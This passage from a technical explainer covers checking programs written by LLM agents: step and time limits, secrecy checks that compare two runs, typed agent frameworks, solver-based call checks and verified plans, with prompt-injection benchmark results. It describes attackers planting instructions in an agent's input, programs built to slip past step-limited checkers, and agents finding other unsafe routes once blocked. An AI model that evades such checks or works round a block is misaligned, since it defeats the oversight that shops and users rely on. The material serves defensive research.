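| The program's public output doesn't depend on a secret | No | No |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

Suppose a program sends the customer a message immediately if a secret flag is off, but runs a long computation before sending the same message if the flag is on. Ignoring the delay, the program keeps the secret only if the computation ends. While the computation is running, an observer can't tell whether the message is late or will never come. The same is true of a program that runs a computation before answering a request. An observer also can't confirm that the program answers every request, because they only ever see finitely many answers and the next request may get none.

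Raising the step limit doesn't remove the problem, because a program can count down from a large enough number *d* before making the forbidden call. In Pérez-Acle's model the call happens at step 2*d* + 3, so *d* = 500,000 puts it just past a limit of one million steps. A program can also answer every request in a finite test set and loop forever on some other request. A checker that reads the branch conditions would find this special case and add a run for it, but no single step limit is enough for every program.

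Such programs rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions. Of those he could classify, 1.6% performed the forbidden action. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. However, an attacker who can plant an instruction for the agent could get it to write such a program deliberately.

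### What a time limit changes

If the interpreter stops every program after *T* steps, a checker can always find out whether a program makes a forbidden call on a given input by running it for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can get the correct answer faster for every program by reading its code.

The proof uses a program that contains a copy of the checker. The program runs this copy on its own code and the limit *T*, then makes the forbidden call if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives with enough time left to act on it is therefore wrong, so a checker that is always right must take so long that the program reaches its limit first. On an ordinary computer, this means at least *T*/*c* steps for large *T*, where *c* is a constant that depends on the checker. The program can stay short as *T* grows, because only the number *T*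 in its text has to change.

Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong about the program built against it at every limit. These seven included one that flipped a coin, one that stopped after half the steps, and one that searched the code for the forbidden call.

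Memory limits have a similar effect. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, so a checker can in principle decide whether it ever breaks the rule. But a checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps for some programs. With only 64 bits, that takes about 585 years at a billion steps per second.

A check that is always faster than running the program must therefore sometimes be wrong or leave a program undecided. For a safety certificate, leaving the program undecided is clearly better, and a checker does this when it records a path as unresolved.

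### A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program

The impossibility results concern a gatekeeper that must admit every safe program and no unsafe one. In practice, it can be enough to admit some of the safe ones. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs and *O* the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It then needs a set *A* such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

*A* contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a correct verdict exists exactly when some such *A* is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine whether a program belongs to it. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a procedure that can confirm every member of *A* is enough. The proof works because the programs a correct gatekeeper admits form such a set, and a procedure for recognizing such a set can serve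 as a gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, *A* must equal *P*, which the earlier proof rules out.

One suitable set, *A*, contains the programs that follow a restricted language's grammar, run under enforced bounds and pass in every cell. A parser can check the grammar, and the exploration always ends because there are finitely many paths and each solver query has a limit. Every program in *A* is safe under the certificate's assumptions. The Goldbach program is not in *A* because its loop has no maximum number of rounds.

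The set also leaves out safe programs, such as those with a path that the solver can't resolve. This often matters little, because the shop doesn't mind which program does a task, and the agent can write another if the checker rejects a safe one. It matters more if the set is too crude. Pérez-Acle compared a very simple set, the programs that contain no forbidden action, with the set of all safe programs in small finite models. The simple set included 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

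### Rules that compare two runs

The monitor described earlier reads one trace at a time, so it can't judge whether a program keeps a secret. Suppose `get_order` also returns `flagged`, which is true if the shop suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must not be able to find this out. The agent writes a program that answers questions about returns:

```python
def reply(order_id):
    order = get_order(order_id)
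    if order.age <= 30:
        send_message(order_id, "You can return this order.")
    elif order.flagged:
        send_message(order_id, "Our review found no right of return.")
    else:
        send_message(order_id, "The return period has ended.")
```

The leak occurs because the choice of message depends on the flag. None of the three messages is a violation in itself. If the shop sent the second one to everybody with an old order, it would reveal nothing. Detecting the leak therefore requires comparing two runs. Computer scientists call a rule that compares runs a *hyperproperty*.

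To check it, the checker runs the program twice on the same order, with the flag off and on, and compares what the customer sees:

```python
def leaks(order):
    seen = []
    for flagged in (False, True):
        trace = run_reply(order._replace(flagged=flagged))
        seen.append([call[:2] for call in trace if call[0] == "send_message"])
    return seen[0] != seen[1]
```

Here `run_reply` runs the program against the stand-in and returns the trace. Two pairs of runs are enough:

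| Age of the order | Message with the flag off | Message with the flag on | Does it leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | You can return this order. | You can return this order. | no |
| 100 days | The return period has ended. | Our review found no right of return. | **yes** |

A cell is now a set of pairs. With the flag off, the program can take its first or third path, and with the flag on, its first or second. This gives four combinations, but two are infeasible because the same order would have to be both at most 30 days old and over 30. A program with *p* paths can have up to *p*<sup>2</sup> pairs of paths. If the messages contain calculated amounts, two runs on the same pair of paths may agree for some orders and differ for others. The checker can then treat both runs and the comparison as one longer program and use its paths as cells, as it does with a monitor.

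The shop also has to decide what the customer can observe. Suppose the agent fixes the messages but has a human review every flagged order before the program replies. The function above finds no leak, although a flagged customer may wait a day for an answer. Pérez-Acle also leaves timing out of his definition of secrecy. For a stricter check, the shop could compare every tool call in the two traces, which would reveal the extra call to `ask_human`.

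Bounds make comparing two runs reliable, because both runs end and no later message can change the result. In Pérez-Acle's experiment with random programs, a time-limited secrecy test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, and longer limits didn't help. All the wrongly rejected programs he examined published the same endless sequence at different speeds in their two runs. The test wrongly rejected none of the 305,340 compliant programs whose runs both ended in time.

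Bounds also make it easier to verify that the program answers every request. If every run ends, the monitor only has to check at the end of each trace that the program has answered them all.

### What to do with a finished exploration

An exploration can end in four ways that call for different decisions:

| Result | What the shop knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell passed under enforced bounds | The rule holds for every input that the assumptions allow | Run the program, and check the assumptions about the tools as it runs |
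| Every cell passed under assumed bounds | The rule holds up to the bounds | Enforce the bounds and then run it, or add a check before each call |
| Some paths are unresolved | Those paths may break the rule | Repair the program so that the checker can explore them, or else add a check or refuse |
| The checker found a violation | A known input breaks the rule | Repair the program and explore it again, or refuse |

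If a check finds a violation but also leaves paths unresolved, the result counts as a violation. Before acting on it, the shop should look at the input that triggered it, because the stand-in may have returned something that the real tool never returns. In that case, the shop should correct the stand-in and record the new assumption.

After a repair, the checker must explore every path again because the agent may have fixed only the example it saw. If the checker reports a lost order of 24,000 cents, the agent might add a special case for exactly that amount, and an order of 24,001 cents would still fail.

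Whether to add a check or refuse the program depends on what happens when the check stops it. If a check blocks a program that only handles one refund, a human can take over. If the program cancels a subscription before refunding it, a blocked refund leaves the customer with neither the subscription nor the money. The shop should then refuse the program or have the agent put the refund first.

A certificate covers only what the checker ran, so it must name the exact code, interpreter and tool versions. An agent may write a slightly different program if it receives the same request again, so the certificate should contain a digest of the program's text, which the interpreter compares with the code before running it. The interpreter's version matters because built-in functions can change. For example, Python's `isdigit` follows the Unicode character tables, and a newer version of Python may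 recognize additional digits. The program could then accept an input that it rejected during the check. The certificate should also record any interpreter settings that enforce the bounds. A tool can also change after the check and stop matching its stand-in.

### Types for code that doesn't exist yet

Exploration needs the program's complete text. If an agent must read a document before deciding what to do next, part of its code doesn't exist when the run starts. One solution is to type-check each new piece of code. A *type* describes what kind of value an expression produces and, in some languages, what effects it may have, such as writing to a file.

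*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system for agents that write Haskell. The developer's code requests a program of a certain type from a language model. If the program doesn't have that type, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs, and the model tries again. An accepted program can request more code from the model, which must pass the same kind of check.

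In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from the DBLP database. Only the function that fetches an entry can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the file accepts no other type. The shop could handle approvals the same way. Only `ask_human` would create an `Approval`, which contains the order number, and the tool for refunds over 10,000 cents would require one. The tool for smaller refunds would reject larger amounts. A program that passes anything else to the large-refund tool wouldn't compile, and the checker wouldn't have to list paths, even for a program with an endless loop.

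Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee the language's types give for ordinary programs also holds when a model writes part of the code. The proof replaces each request to the model with an ordinary function that calls the model, type-checks the reply and runs it. The theorem covers properties of a program's whole set of traces, so it also applies to secrecy.

For secrecy, ELBA uses an existing library called LIO, which labels data by its source and who may see it. Once a program has read secret data, LIO stops it from writing anywhere that would reveal the secret. This rule is cautious, so if `get_order` returned the fraud flag and the order's age under one secret label, LIO would block every later message to the customer, including messages that don't depend on the flag. LIO also does some checks while the program runs, so it can stop a program halfway.

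Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All four models resisted the benchmark's ordinary injections even without policies. To simulate a successful injection, the researchers then forced the model that was reading an injected instruction to treat it as its task. Each number below is out of 735 runs:

| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | Attacks resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
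|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The benchmark's scorer counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found that the agents had only opened a harmless web address.

Enforcing the policies reduced the share of completed tasks from 67–76% to 40–48%. CaMeL, a system in which the model writes the whole program before it reads any data, completed about half as many tasks as ELBA when both enforced policies. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because it calls the model again as new data arrives. Type errors added little time, with an average of 0.13 retries per run.

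*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Scala. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from an account balance and then returns text where the program expects a number. LACUNA rejects the code, so the balance stays the same. Python would subtract the money before detecting the wrong type. LACUNA can also limit which tools a piece of code may use, but developers have to switch on Scala's safe mode to stop code from bypassing the limit through reflection or by launching other programs.

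On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 89% of the Scala code that a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote for one group of tasks. In 949 attacks from AgentDojo, seven succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues point out that types can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the task needs. For instance, a program with permission to issue refunds can still refund the wrong order.

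### Checking each call before it happens

For an unresolved path, the most direct addition is a check just before each tool call. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses the solver Z3 for this check. A language model helps translate the written policy into logical constraints under human guidance. When the agent plans a call, Z3 checks the call's arguments and the agent's observations against these constraints, and the system blocks any call that violates them. On TauBench, another customer-service benchmark, this reduced violations while maintaining overall accuracy.

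The guarantee covers only what the constraints express. Each call requires a solver query, and someone has to check the translation. To keep the guarantee, the shop would also have to block calls for which Z3 returns "unknown". The monitor's few lines of Python would do the same job for the approval rule, so a solver is more useful for policies with many interacting conditions.

Fixed constraints don't work well for an assistant that handles all kinds of tasks. It has to transfer money when a user asks it to refund whoever sent her money last week, but it must not transfer any when she only asks for a summary of her inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. This model is given only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an instruction planted in an email can't influence the policy.

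A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls and can refer to earlier results. For the refund, it would require the agent to list the user's transactions first, then allow a transfer only to someone on that list and for the amount received. An automaton tracks the agent's progress and denies any call that doesn't fit. If the user asks the agent to complete the items on a to-do list, the policy leaves a gap, which Sapien fills in after the agent has fetched the list. Because these policies apply to sequences of calls, a checker could also use one as the monitor in an exploration.

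Sapien completed only a few percent fewer tasks than an agent without restrictions. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether each policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks on Toolathlon.

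No human checks these policies, and a vague request leads to a permissive policy. Sapien also assumes that the tools behave as documented. A hijacked agent can still refuse to work or leak information through the order or timing of permitted calls.

### Plans that help after a blocked call

Blocking a call prevents one violation but doesn't complete the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handle transactions. The system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to continue. This result comes from a single study, and the survey says that others need to replicate it.

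*Soteria* addresses this problem by verifying a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. The model writes the plan in a small language of states and conditions, and can reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures. The program verifier Dafny checks that each call meets its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run follows the policy. To check the policy, it keeps a symbolic record of earlier calls and of where each value came from.

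One example is a plan that looks up an airline reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires the agent to check whether the customer has already taken any of the flights, but the plan leaves this out. The verifier rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it before anything happens to the reservation.

The agent that carries out the plan is a language model and may depart from it, so a monitor checks every call and blocks violations. The agent then sees the remaining steps of the plan and can choose a permitted one. If the model can't produce a fully verified plan within its allowed attempts, the system uses the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor for the rest. If a tool returns something its contract excludes, the system ends the run because the verification is no longer valid.

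On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, no run violated the policy with any of the four models, while the best alternative followed it in at most 93% of cases. The monitor blocks every call that breaks the same formal rules, so the success rate is stronger evidence for the verified plans than the perfect compliance score. It was between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, and 1.7 times as high on average. The main drawback is the preparation, since people have to go through each policy clause by clause and check or complete the formal rules.

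When a shop adds a blocking check to an explored program, the check can refuse a call, which never happened during the original exploration. To prepare for this, the shop can add refusal to the answers the stand-in may return at every call. The checker can then show what the program does after a refusal, including whether it retries, stops halfway or looks for another way to pay.
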